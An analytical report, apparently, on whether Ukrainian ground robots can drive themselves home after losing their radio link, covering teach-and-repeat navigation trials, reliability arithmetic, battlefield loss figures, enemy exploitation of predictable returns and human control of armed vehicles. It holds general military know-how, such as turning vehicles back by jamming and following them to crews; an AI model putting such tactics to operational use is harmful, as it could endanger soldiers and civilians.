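The vehicle only needs to know where it is relative to the nearest few metres of path. Suppose the software makes a heading error of 0.1 degrees in every 5 m piece of the path, always to the same side. Within one piece, this moves the path sideways by less than 1 cm. Over 5 km, the errors add up to 100 degrees, so the map of a straight road curves round and ends about 4 km from the true end. A vehicle that steered by coordinates on this map would get lost. If it matched the pieces one after another instead, the errors would barely affect it, because they don't carry over from one match to the next.

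Furgale and Barfoot's map of a drive of nearly 5 km was very inaccurate compared with the GPS track, yet their longest autonomous run, 3.2 km, was on this route. *2Fast-2Lamaa* (2024) reports a similar result with lidar. The map drifted, but the typical sideways error when localising on later drives was under 3 cm.

This method limits the vehicle to routes it has already driven. The vehicle cannot cut across a field to a rally point, because its map may put that point on the wrong side of a village. It should also store the state of the radio link with each submap rather than with a coordinate, or it will not find the last place where it had contact.

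A drone could supply the missing routes. In *UAV See, UGV Do* (2025), researchers turned aerial photographs into a 3D model, drove a route through the model on a computer, and had a real vehicle follow that route using lidar. The vehicle drove one 350 m loop round a car park ten times, though paved ground with buildings is an easy case. A crew that already flies a drone over its robot could use the method to prepare a route to a rally point.

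### From stereo camera to radar

Furgale and Barfoot tested their system on 27 routes, around their institute in Toronto and on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic. In 60 repeats the rover covered 32.9 km, 99.6% of it autonomously, and people drove the other 128 m. Four of the repeats did not get to the end, which matters more for a vehicle that nobody can reach. Whenever the rover needed help, it stopped and signalled the operator, but a vehicle that has lost its radio link cannot send that signal.

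The share driven autonomously also depends on what the researchers count. In the single-camera test in *Monocular Visual Teach and Repeat Aided by Local Ground Planarity* (2017), a parked vehicle blocked the path and somebody had to drive the robot by hand for 59 m. The researchers excluded this stretch from the rate. If they had included it, the rate over the full 1,370 m would have been at most 95.7%. The exclusion is fair in a test of image matching, but a robot returning under fire would have been stuck behind the parked vehicle.

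Camera systems can be cheap. The one in *Fast and Robust Bio-inspired Teach and Repeat Navigation* (2020) relies mainly on wheel odometry and uses a low-resolution camera to correct the heading and the distance along the path. It is meant for low-cost robots with poor odometry, like most of the ground robots in Ukraine.

Other versions use lidar instead of a camera. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) reports on one in a Canadian forest in winter, mostly on narrow trails. The robot had little room for error there because it could not drive through the vegetation on either side.

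Radar has longer waves that pass through dust and smoke more easily, but it gives a coarser picture. Earlier systems reduced each radar scan to a few strong reflections, which works among buildings and poorly among bushes. Krawciw, Lisus and colleagues (2026), in *DRT&R*, match the whole radar image instead. Their vehicle, a Warthog about the size of a small car, drove more than 10 km off-road by itself at 1 m/s. These are its typical distances from the taught path, with the routes in order from the most to the least structured surroundings:

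| Route | Radar, strong reflections only | Radar, whole image | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dome | 5.0 cm | 3.8 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Garage | 5.4 cm | 5.1 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Grassy | 11.8 cm | 6.0 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Woody | 13.0 cm | 4.8 cm | 4.0 cm |

On a longer loop of 1.3 km, the typical error was 6.2 cm and the largest 40 cm. The older method got worse as the surroundings became less regular, while the new one stayed about as accurate as lidar. But the software ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, which together with the radar would probably add a lot to the price of a $10,000 robot. Unlike a camera, lidar and radar also send out signals that an enemy can detect.

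### Seeing the route from the other side

In most of these tests, the vehicle repeated a route in the direction it had been taught. A vehicle that turns round and drives home sees the other side of the houses and trees it passed on the way out. *LoST?* (2018) explains that this is hard for a camera because large parts of a scene are not visible from both directions. Two cameras facing each other along a road see the same stretch only if they are some distance apart, so even a correct match links pictures taken from different places.

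Software can still recognise the place. In *Don't Look Back*, Garg, Suenderhauf and Milford (2018) improved recognition on reversed routes by matching sequences of pictures by the type of place they show. But recognising a street is much easier than measuring an offset of 30 cm from the old track. The system in *Robust Visual Teach and Repeat for UGVs Using 3D Semantic Maps* (2021) does steer a ground robot backwards along a taught path. It matches recognisable objects, in its example a bottle and an umbrella, instead of small details. A muddy field has fewer recognisable objects to match.

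The simplest remedy is to keep the camera pointing the way it pointed on the outward trip. Furgale and Barfoot's rover did this by driving backwards when necessary, so it could follow a route in either direction. On some routes, including some more than 450 m long, another program drove the rover out, and the rover then returned along its own track by itself. A rear camera would let a vehicle turn round and drive home forwards, because it would then have the view that the front camera had on the way out. A spinning lidar or radar covers all directions, so turning the vehicle mainly rotates the scan. Krawciw and colleagues reported no runs against the taught direction, so this advantage is plausible but untested in their system.

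The closest test of an emergency return used a drone. Warren, Greeff and colleagues (2018), in *There's No Place Like Home*, flew it out by GPS through a mock village of shipping containers in Alberta while its computer built a visual map. They then simulated a GPS failure by manually switching the drone to its return mode. It flew back along the 450 m path using only its stereo camera. A motorised mount kept turning the camera towards the view recorded at the nearest point of the outward flight, whichever way the drone tilted.

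The drone completed all three trials without losing track of its position. Three successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The drone stayed within 1.5 m of its path most of the time but strayed by up to 3.6 m at corners, because the steering method did not account for bends. An error of that size hardly matters in the air, but it could put a ground robot on a farm track in the ditch. Like the 2010 rover, the drone relied on people when something went wrong. If its data arrived too late, a safety program handed control back to the pilot.

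### Changed light and a single outward trip

Returning straight after the link loss is easier because the light changes little in a few minutes. To test how long a camera's record stays usable outdoors, Furgale and Barfoot left a camera at a taught spot and had it match the view every 30 seconds. Matching failed after ten hours. They ran this trial only once, but their drives were consistent with the result. Low sun and changes between overcast and sunny weather caused particular trouble, because shadows create new points and hide old ones. The supply robot that sets off at dusk would have more difficulty, since it may have to return in the dark an hour later. *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport* also lists dependence on ambient light as a drawback of stereo cameras, one that lidar and radar do not share.

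For cameras, the best-tested remedy is to record the route several times. Robohub describes VT&R 2.0, a successor to the 2010 system, which compares the live picture with several earlier drives along the same path. It drove over 140 km in eleven days on a network of paths in a Canadian gravel pit, 99.6% of it autonomously, as the light and weather changed. The method in *Robust Visual Teach-and-Repeat Navigation with Flexible Topo-metric Graph Map Representation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) groups neighbouring pictures into a local map, matches the live view against the whole group, and can add new observations to the record later.

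A robot returning from its first trip along a route has only its outward pass to match against. Warren and colleagues point out that this is true of their drone by definition. A robot that supplies the same position every night can also use records from earlier trips, provided that it keeps them and the crew doesn't swap vehicles.

A vehicle that has driven the route only once also has no second recording to fill a gap in the first. Six of the 27 teaching drives in 2010 produced maps with at least one break, usually because the computer had dropped pictures and the software could no longer connect one view to the next. Researchers can teach the route again, but a vehicle on its way home can only drive to the end of the last good submap, stop, and try to recognise the beginning of the next one. If that fails, the 2010 system needs an operator. A teleoperated outward trip is likely to produce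 more breaks than a careful teaching drive, because the driver is thinking about mines and drones rather than smooth camera movement. The vehicle should therefore check its record as it drives and warn the crew of a break while the radio link still works.

### Snow, craters and smoke

Snow is the best-studied change in the ground. Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, sent a tracked Warthog along a route of about 570 m in a forest north of Quebec City in March. They gave it maps from three different dates and had packed the forest trail with a snowmobile first. A flat battery corrupted the lidar logs, so these results are for radar:

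| Age of the map | Snow when recorded | Driven autonomously | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | 1.07 m | 100% | None that needed a person |
| 44 days | 0.92 m | 91.8% | Snowdrifts made the old path too hard to drive |
| 113 days | None | 84.1%, but only part of the route | The robot could not make a sharp turn, then failed to find its place again |

With the 44-day map, the robot never lost its position while driving, but it could not get along the path. Better matching would not fix this. A shell crater would probably cause the same failure, because the houses and trees would still match the map while the taught path led into the hole. The 2010 system had no obstacle detection, and Boxan and colleagues concluded that future systems need at least basic obstacle avoidance and a way to assess the terrain. VT&R 2.0 already had a form of terrain assessment, which it carried out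 separately at each place along the path.

Some faults occurred less than an hour after teaching, so an old map was not the only cause. The radar scans in a flat disc, which tilts with the vehicle. If the vehicle pitches up by 10 degrees, the disc is 3.5 m higher at a distance of 20 m, and the radar may pick up treetops where it had recorded a bank. When the robot crossed a snowbank slightly off its old track, its scans no longer matched the recorded ones, the software misjudged the position, and the robot drove off the path until the ground levelled out. Broken ground near the front could cause the same error in a robot that is only a minute from its last point of contact.

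Lidar had trouble with the snowbanks, which were up to 3 m high beside the ploughed road. When the researchers set the software to ignore everything lower than 1.5 m above the sensor, it could work out its position again from trees and other tall objects. They warn that this would not work in tundra. Shelling may also destroy the tall objects. Snow can also change the surroundings overnight. *FoMo* (Boxan, 2026) cites an earlier field test in which a lidar system could no longer work out its position after a snowstorm.

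Mud probably hinders driving more than matching, at least for lidar and radar, but it can cover a camera lens. Smoke hides the scene from a camera and scatters a lidar's laser light. Radar is the obvious alternative, and Krawciw and colleagues use it partly because it resists smoke and dust, but their off-road runs did not test that resistance. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any version on ground that came under fire between the outward trip and the return, so all conclusions about shelling rest on analogy with snow.

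### Lanka Robotics' 100 metres

Lanka Robotics sells a supply robot called Mamut, which carries up to 200 kg, but the company's main product is a navigation module for other manufacturers' vehicles. In late 2025 its co-founder, whom the reports call only Sofia, said the system could drive a robot for 100 m without a radio link or GPS. It uses a camera to assess the ground and choose a route. At Mamut's top speed of 15 km/h, 100 m takes 24 seconds. That distance would be enough to cross a radio shadow behind trees or to cover the 20 m back to the bend in the supply run, but not to get out of the middle of a jammed area with a radius of 2.5 km.

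The accounts differ on whether the module can already return. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* says it can stay on course or go back to the last point of stable connection, while dev.ua says robots with the module *will* be able to do this. Both draw on the same interview with Defender Media, so neither confirms the other. TechUkraine lists retracing successful routes, avoiding obstacles and detecting mines as future features. A cautious reading is that Lanka had demonstrated a short drive without an operator, and that automatic return was still planned.

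Sofia said the company had tested the system successfully on a training ground with Mamut, had agreed to work with the makers of two other robots, and was handing the system over to military units for trials. She did not say how many test runs there were or how many failed, and no results from the military trials seem to be public. The company was seeking $1 million in investment at the time, which is a reason to treat the 100 m figure as a best case.

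The nearest published equivalent is an older laboratory system described by Lavrenov, Su and Magid (2018). The robot builds a map while a person drives it remotely, detects the loss of the network from the incoming data packets, and plans its own way back to the start. It thus combines link-loss detection with navigation, which most teach-and-repeat systems keep separate. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, a Ukrainian ground robot travelled almost 20 km, compared with Lanka's 100 m, but on a route that troops had scanned beforehand. DARPA's RACER software needs neither GPS nor a prepared map, though it runs on far larger vehicles.

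Sofia says foreign autonomy systems cost $100,000 to $200,000 and that hers will cost significantly less, even with a robot included. She is describing her competitors, so the figures may be too high. If they are roughly right, a foreign system would cost ten to twenty times as much as the robot it is meant to bring back.

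## How reliable automatic return is

Lanka Robotics has given a distance of 100 m for its navigation module, but no success rate. A crew deciding whether to switch on automatic return needs the success rate more than the distance, and that rate depends on what counts as success.

### What counts as success

A return can restore the link, save the vehicle or let the mission continue, but it may do only one of these. In Ulam and Arkin's simulation, pairs of robots that retraced their routes regained contact sooner than pairs that did not try to, but only 34% of the robots reached their goals.

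A mission can also succeed when most of its vehicles are lost. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* describes a Ukrainian soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side lost six ground robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive on a 64 km mission.

Automatic return must be much more reliable for a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier than for an empty supply robot, because losing the vehicle may mean losing the soldier. According to Euromaidan Press, soldiers cannot risk evacuation on a robot that might lose its radio signal or satellite navigation and leave them exposed to drones.

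The success rate of automatic return also needs to be compared with the result of doing nothing. In Syria, the operator of the Uran-9 lost control 19 times and regained it within a minute in 17 of those cases. If the vehicle had started back at once each time, its makers could have claimed at least 17 successful returns out of 19, or 89%, although waiting would have worked just as well. A fair test would exclude cases where the link recovers by itself, or compare returning vehicles with vehicles that stay put.

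### Five steps in a row

For a return to restore the link, the vehicle has to detect the loss, know its position, have a clear path, keep working, and find a usable link at its destination. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. These values are purely illustrative:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.72

The return fails more than one time in four, even though no single step fails more than one time in ten. The vehicle reaches its destination in 80% of attempts, but in about 8% of all attempts it arrives and still has no link. Perfect detection would raise the overall success rate by less than one percentage point, while halving the risk of a blocked path would raise it by four.

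The step most likely to fail in an automatic return depends on the distance. For the 20 m back to the bend in the supply run, it is regaining the radio link at the destination. Over several kilometres, the path and the vehicle's estimate of its position matter far more. War on the Rocks reports that supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km through the zone under drone attack, while many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km.

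The chance of at least one failure also grows with repeated returns. A vehicle that completes a single return 80% of the time completes three in a row only 51% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct only if the steps fail independently. In an attack, one event can cause several failures. A jammer that breaks the radio link may also block GPS, and may still be jamming the last point of contact when the vehicle gets there. Shelling can damage the vehicle and block its path.

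This overlap actually improves the average, because several failures at once spoil only one return. With the five values above, the success rate would be 69% if no two steps ever failed together and 90% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. But the average then hides how bad the worst cases are. Suppose one link loss in ten happens under attack:

| Step | Average | Quiet conditions | Under attack |
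|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Knowing the position | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Clear path | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Working vehicle | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Link at the destination | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| **Whole return** | **0.79** | **0.88** | **0.06** |

These values are also invented, but they average to the original five. The 0.79 is the average of the two outcomes, weighted nine to one. A unit that tested the vehicle in quiet conditions would measure 88% and could badly overestimate the vehicle's chances of returning under attack. If half of all losses happened under attack, the success rate would fall to 47%.

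A designer should therefore estimate the reliability of each step separately for each set of conditions. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* does this for breakdowns by extending the standard measure, mean time to failure, so that the failure rate depends on operating conditions. It uses the result to predict a robot's chance of failing on a mission.

### Breakdowns

The best-known figures on breakdowns are about twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 robot models. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examines 44 failures from 13 studies and reports a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted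 as a failure. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) cites the same range. Because these works share authors and probably much of their data, they are closer to a single source than to three independent ones.

If breakdowns happen at a steady rate, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is

e^(−t ÷ mean time between failures).

| Driving time | Breakdown every 6 hours on average | Breakdown every 20 hours on average |
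|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (20 m at 6 km/h) | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 30 minutes (3 km at 6 km/h) | 92% | 98% |
| 4.9 hours | 44% | 78% |

The risk of a breakdown is therefore negligible while the vehicle returns to the bend, but real on the way home. The last row shows the average sortie length for a Termit supply robot that, according to the Lowy Institute, drove for 88.5 hours in a month. At the old rates, it would have broken down between 4 and 15 times in that month. The soldier who gave the figures did not say how many times it actually broke down.

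Carlson found that physical failures were most common in the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move and handle things. Short radio range in cities and too little bandwidth were also common problems, so the robots that most needed to return may have been no more mechanically reliable than the rest.

The consequences of a breakdown matter even more for automatic return. In the studies for which Carlson reports whether failures could be repaired in the field, two-thirds could be. But in one study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired it. Even a loose cable, which a nearby technician can easily fix, can end the mission of a robot that nobody can reach. The team near Kharkiv described by CEPA did recover a broken-down robot with its towing robot, but the driver had a working link to the towing robot and still needed several attempts to hook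 the broken one.

Battlefield reports give little reason for confidence in today's vehicles, though they may be more reliable than those of 2004. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, a ground-robot commander with Ukraine's 108th Separate Assault Battalion describes wheels clogged with mud, failed electronics and unreliable first missions. War on the Rocks reports that vehicles that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat.

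Skinner, writing for Shephard Media, quotes the US Army's programme manager for ground robots, who said that some 800 had been destroyed in combat and thousands had been repaired and returned to action. Without the number of missions, these figures do not give a failure rate. But repair crews need the vehicle back, so an automatic return that brings a damaged robot close to its crew may still be very useful.

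### Navigation on difficult ground

A vehicle in working order can still fail to find or follow its path. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in February 2026 that reliable autonomous navigation was especially difficult for ground vehicles and that he did not think the Ukrainians were "there yet", according to Defense One (2026). He was giving his understanding as an outside analyst, not reporting a test result. The Lava regiment's run of nearly 20 km came later that year, but it was a single run on a route scanned beforehand.

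A better estimate comes from Furgale and Barfoot's rover, which reached the end of 56 of its 60 repeat drives, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 84% to 98%. The illustrative chain used 0.95 for position and 0.90 for the path, which together give 86%. This falls within the interval, so those values are not unduly pessimistic. The 93% also includes some drives on which people helped the rover, and none of the drives took place under attack.

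Much larger numbers come from automated validation. *RoboVAST* (2026) reports the results of tens of thousands of navigation runs in two sets, leaving out failures at start-up:

| Set | Successful runs | Failed runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 31,714 | 609 | 98.1% |
| Robustness, with sensor dropouts, noise and long tasks | 26,041 | 5,409 | 82.8% |

The failure rate was nine times as high in the robustness set, though the longer tasks may account for part of that. About two-thirds of the failures in that set came from test variants that succeeded on other runs. One successful run through a difficult place is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, even if the place has not changed.

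*RoboVAST* also found that failures clustered at corners, at doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight hallways. These were indoor maps, so the pattern may not apply to fields and farm tracks. If it does, the vehicle would often have to start driving itself in one of the places where it is most likely to fail, because radio links also tend to fail behind corners and walls.

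Difficult stretches outdoors can also cluster. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that walking robots operated autonomously for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the mission time. The safety operator tended to step in often and briefly, but only in some parts of the missions. A returning vehicle could cross most of a wood without trouble and still be unable to get through one thicket alone. The researchers warn against firm claims about the robots' autonomy because they kept changing the system and tested it under different conditions.

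### Losses in Ukraine

A Ukrainian commander guessed that 95 of 100 missions like the casualty run over Starlink alone would fail. His guess does not describe how reliable automatic return is. On that run, the robot had to use a regular road, and the whole route lay where nobody could stay in the open. He told CEPA that it was "just luck" that the robot had survived.

The large number of interruptions makes the guess more plausible. If the connection dropped 340 times and the robot had a 99.1% chance of surviving each interruption, it would have only a 5% chance of completing the run. A fallback that shortened each stop would help a great deal on such a mission.

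Apparently the same commander gave Euromaidan Press a very different figure for his own company, which also uses mesh radio, Wi-Fi and fibre. It had lost two vehicles in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to an FPV drone. That is a loss rate of 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 11.5%. He counted lost vehicles rather than failed missions, so the figure would not include a robot that turned back with its load.

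A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute says that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. At that rate, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of seven robots gets through, which is consistent with the rescue that took seven robots. But "some conditions" could mean only the worst periods on the worst routes.

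UNIAN cites a platoon commander who reported three or four vehicles destroyed in a week. At the Kharkiv company's loss rate, that many losses would take about 105 missions. The average Ukrainian unit with ground robots ran about 14 missions a week in May 2026, and three or four losses in 14 missions would be a loss rate of around a quarter. This rough comparison suggests that loss rates vary greatly between sectors.

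Larger totals do not show how reliable automatic return is. Artan, a special operations unit of Ukraine's military intelligence, says its ground robots drove 4,258 km in the summer of 2026, rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies. However, London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles or journeys this involved. The official monthly counts also leave out the number of attempts, since the Kyiv Independent reports that units log successful missions.

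Ukraine's defence ministry publishes more about Russian losses. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026. The monthly total ranged from 215 in March to 511 in August, excluding the incomplete month of November. Brave1 specialists checked each hit on video.

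These hits cannot be turned into a loss rate either, because the number of Russian missions is missing. Ukrainian units hit 466 Russian robots in October. The loss rate would be 1.5% per mission if Russia ran as many missions as Ukraine that month, and 15% if it ran a tenth as many. War on the Rocks reports that Russia runs far fewer missions than Ukraine, which suggests a rate towards the higher end of that range. The count also does not separate robots under control from those that had lost their link, so it cannot show whether automatic return would have saved any of them.

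### When the enemy expects a return

Automatic return is predictable, and an enemy can exploit that. If a vehicle retraces its route, an enemy who saw it go out knows where to watch or lay mines. An enemy can also turn a vehicle back by interfering with the link, without having to hit it. If the vehicle then drives all the way home, a drone can follow it to the crew. These risks follow from how automatic return works, and it is unclear how often they occur in practice. But Russian drones already patrol supply routes, and War on the Rocks notes that transferring loads between vehicles creates patterns that reconnaissance can detect.

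A crew could vary the route by storing routes from earlier missions and having the vehicle return along a different one. This helps only where there is a choice of routes, and the team near Kharkiv had just two viable roads in its sector, both patrolled by Russian drones. Changing the route also gives up the main advantage of retracing, which is that the vehicle has just crossed that ground safely.

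Varying the return route to avoid an ambush can easily reduce the vehicle's chance of getting home. Suppose the outward route has a 10% chance of an ambush, and the vehicle otherwise gets back along it 90% of the time. Its chance of getting home is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. If choosing between two routes halves the risk of ambush to 5% but lowers the chance of otherwise getting through to 80%, the chance of getting home falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Varied routes are therefore worth using mainly when the alternatives are nearly as well known as the outward route.

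Waiting points protect the crew by keeping the returning vehicle away from their position. The vehicle stops under cover at some distance, and the operators collect it or bring it in when they have reason to think nobody followed it. This takes time and battery charge, and may require another trip through dangerous ground to fetch the vehicle. A long wait may be unacceptable if the vehicle is carrying a casualty. The crew also needs several waiting points, because an enemy can learn to watch one that the vehicle uses every night.

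Limiting the number of repeated returns keeps a vehicle from driving back and forth under interference until its battery is empty. After the second return, for example, the vehicle could stop under cover and leave the next decision to its operator. However, this would also stop a vehicle with an ordinary reception problem that might have regained the link on the third attempt. A longer delay before the return also helps against brief interference, but it leaves the vehicle standing in the open for longer.

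Automatic return does not protect a vehicle from an FPV drone that has already found it. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Euromaidan Press that these drones were "the number-one threat" to ground robots. Crews avoid driving in daylight for this reason, and a vehicle that returns by itself should also account for the time of day. Waiting under cover until dark may be safer than returning immediately, though the operators' information about the battlefield will be out of date by then.

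### How many trials are enough

Three successful returns in a demonstration are weak evidence that a vehicle is reliable. If the probability of a successful return is *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is Rⁿ, so a vehicle that succeeds 72% of the time would pass a three-run demonstration 37% of the time.

To show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough trials that a worse vehicle would rarely pass them all:

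Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R),

rounded up. For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so 59 trials without a failure. One failure does not make the test useless, but it raises the number required:

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
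| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. If they add trials after each failure until the result looks good enough, the confidence is lower than the value in the table.

Testing the whole return is better than testing its five steps separately. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, each has to work about 99% of the time for the return to work 95% of the time. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials for each step, while showing 95% for the whole return takes 59. Tests of single steps still help explain why a return failed.

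Even 59 returns in a row without a failure are hard for a ground robot to complete. At half an hour each, they take 29.5 hours of driving. A vehicle that breaks down every 20 hours on average would have only a 23% chance of finishing them without a breakdown, however good its navigation was.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real missions. Fifty-nine returns along one farm track on one dry afternoon share nearly the same conditions, so they provide little evidence about returns on other ground or in other weather. A useful series would vary the ground, the light, the weather and the place where the link fails. It would include returns with GPS switched off and with an obstacle placed on the track after the vehicle has passed. Testers should also record separately whether the vehicle regained its link, whether it survived and whether it could continue the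 mission.

An enemy who adapts is much harder to include in tests. A return that works 95% of the time on a test range may work far less often once the enemy has learned its pattern. A different vehicle, or a major change to the software or radio, can also make earlier results obsolete. A Ukrainian official interviewed for TWZ's *Inside the effort to build Ukraine’s ground robot arsenal* counted 550 UGV models from 280 companies. Testing each model 59 times would take 32,450 trials.

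That is only slightly more than the 31,398 missions that Ukraine recorded in October 2026. Those missions could provide much of the missing evidence if units also logged their failures, each link loss and what the vehicle did next. The data would need careful analysis, because crews choose where to send their robots and may switch on automatic return mainly on easy routes. Crews would also have to earn points for honest reports of failure, or they would have little reason to file them.

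Makers and armies mostly publish other kinds of information. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine UGV ‘Simba’ rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* (2026) describes videos in which a Ukrainian vehicle completes night missions after losing a wheel and after being hit by an FPV drone. The videos show that the vehicle can survive such damage, but not how often it does. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) says Brave1 regularly tests ground robots in conditions as close as possible to combat and passes soldiers' feedback to the developers, but the article gives no test results. Brave1 or individual makers may well have counted returns after link loss without publishing the numbers.

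The closest published trials do not establish how reliably a ground robot returns after losing its radio link. Furgale and Barfoot's 60 repeats support a reliability of about 85% at 95% confidence, but for route following with people present. The drone that flew home without GPS had only three trials. A buyer who wants 95% reliability from a ground robot that has lost its link should ask for the number of trials, the number of failures and a description of the ground.

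## Human oversight while the vehicle is out of contact

After a ground robot loses its radio link, nobody can step in as a supervisor normally could, so human control depends on what people decided before the link failed. Even a robot that got home after 95% of its link losses would drive for half an hour on each 3 km return with nobody able to stop it.

The debate about autonomous weapons offers a way to work out how much control is left. Its central term, "meaningful human control", has no agreed definition, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four features that most definitions share:

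1. Operators have training, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
2. Operators can intervene and have enough time to do so.
3. The system behaves predictably, and testers have confirmed this.
4. Somebody is accountable for it from design to disposal.

Losing the radio link removes the second feature and the live information in the first. The other two features do not depend on a radio, so a crew keeps some control if the testing and the choices were completed before the link was lost.

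However, a choice made in advance goes out of date. Suppose somebody steps onto a certain track once every five hours on average. The chance that this happens during a drive is

1 − e^(−driving time ÷ average gap).

It is less than 0.1% for the 12 seconds that the supply robot needs to reverse to the bend, and almost 10% for a half-hour drive. The crew's last look at the track is therefore good enough for the short drive but not for the long one.

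### "It is only driving"

The law of war does not exempt automatic return from oversight, even though the vehicle is only driving slowly over ground it has just crossed. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and moving a vehicle is part of an operation. The amount of harm a returning vehicle could cause depends on what it is carrying.

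An empty supply vehicle comes closest to fitting the claim. It carries no explosives or passengers, though it can run over a person lying in the grass. If the enemy captures it, its stored route may lead them to the crew. Losing the link also prevents the crew from sending it on a more urgent task. The 7th Rapid Response Corps, part of Ukraine's air assault forces, describes an FPV drone attack that destroyed a vehicle and wounded several soldiers. A supply robot had just delivered its load nearby, so its crew sent it to the site, where it was the only means of evacuating a critically wounded man. The crew could not have diverted the robot if it had been driving home out of contact.

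When the vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier, the choice of fallback is also a medical decision. In that rescue, the soldier's brigade said that a delay of 10 to 15 minutes could have made it impossible to save him. Stopping and waiting, which is fairly harmless for an empty vehicle, could therefore kill a passenger. Turning back is also dangerous. In a Small Wars Journal article (2025), a Ukrainian named Shipovich says that evacuations need distraction manoeuvres, artillery support and drones. A vehicle that changes direction by itself may leave that protection behind.

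Explosives may be cargo, such as mines and ammunition, or a charge that makes the vehicle a bomb. Automatic return is a particularly bad choice for a vehicle used as a bomb, because it would bring a live charge back to the people who sent it. Detonating the charge after the link is lost would keep it out of enemy hands, but nobody could check who was standing beside it. A charge that explodes when a person approaches would be close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The vehicle should make the fuze safe and stop well away from people.

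A loaded gun can be dangerous even if software cannot fire it. A damaged circuit might set it off, and the barrel may sweep across friendly troops when the vehicle turns back. A gun that software can aim and fire is a bigger problem, because a robot without a link loses the person who decides whether to shoot. It also loses the drones' warnings if it depends on them as the Droid did. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that the Droid relied on drones overhead for its targets.

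The military objection is that an enemy could then disable the gun by jamming its radio link. This is a real drawback for a robot that guards a position, but such a robot mostly stands still and could use a fibre cable.

"Only driving" is therefore a fair description of an empty vehicle that reverses 20 m, and a poor one of the other three.

### The Bizon evacuation

An evacuation on the Pokrovsk front is an example of a ground robot losing contact while carrying a casualty. Levytska (2026) reports the account of the Ukrainian brigade that carried it out in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*. A soldier who had held his position for about a month and a half stepped on a mine and badly injured his foot. Because of mines and enemy fire, his commander saw only two ways to fetch him, on foot or with a ground robot. The brigade sent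 a robot called Bizon, which had to travel 12 km each way.

The robot had carried the soldier about half the route when its crew was ordered to hide it because there were many drones overhead. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so the robot stopped on the road, where an FPV drone hit it. There was no communication for 10 to 15 minutes. The brigade's commander reported a probable strike and wanted to send up a drone to look. About five minutes later, the soldier called him. He had no new wounds. Soldiers from a neighbouring brigade collected him and took him to medical help. The whole operation lasted about 12 hours.

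Levytska does not mention an automatic return, and one probably would not have helped. The robot was standing still when it lost contact, so returning to its last point of contact would not have moved it. If "half the route" means halfway back, retracing its recorded route towards the casualty's position would have taken him some 6 km in the wrong direction. The strike may also have left the robot unable to move. If it had driven off, the neighbouring brigade would probably have had more trouble finding it.

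The passenger ended the uncertainty. If he had been unconscious, the brigade would have had to wait for a drone. A separate radio for the casualty and a switch that lets a conscious passenger stop the vehicle are both cheap precautions. Protection also makes waiting less dangerous. In another evacuation, described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone rescue mission hit mid-operation*, a drone also struck the vehicle, and an armoured capsule saved the casualty from further injury.

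### Directive 3000.09

The United States once had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012), if the link weakened or failed, such a weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

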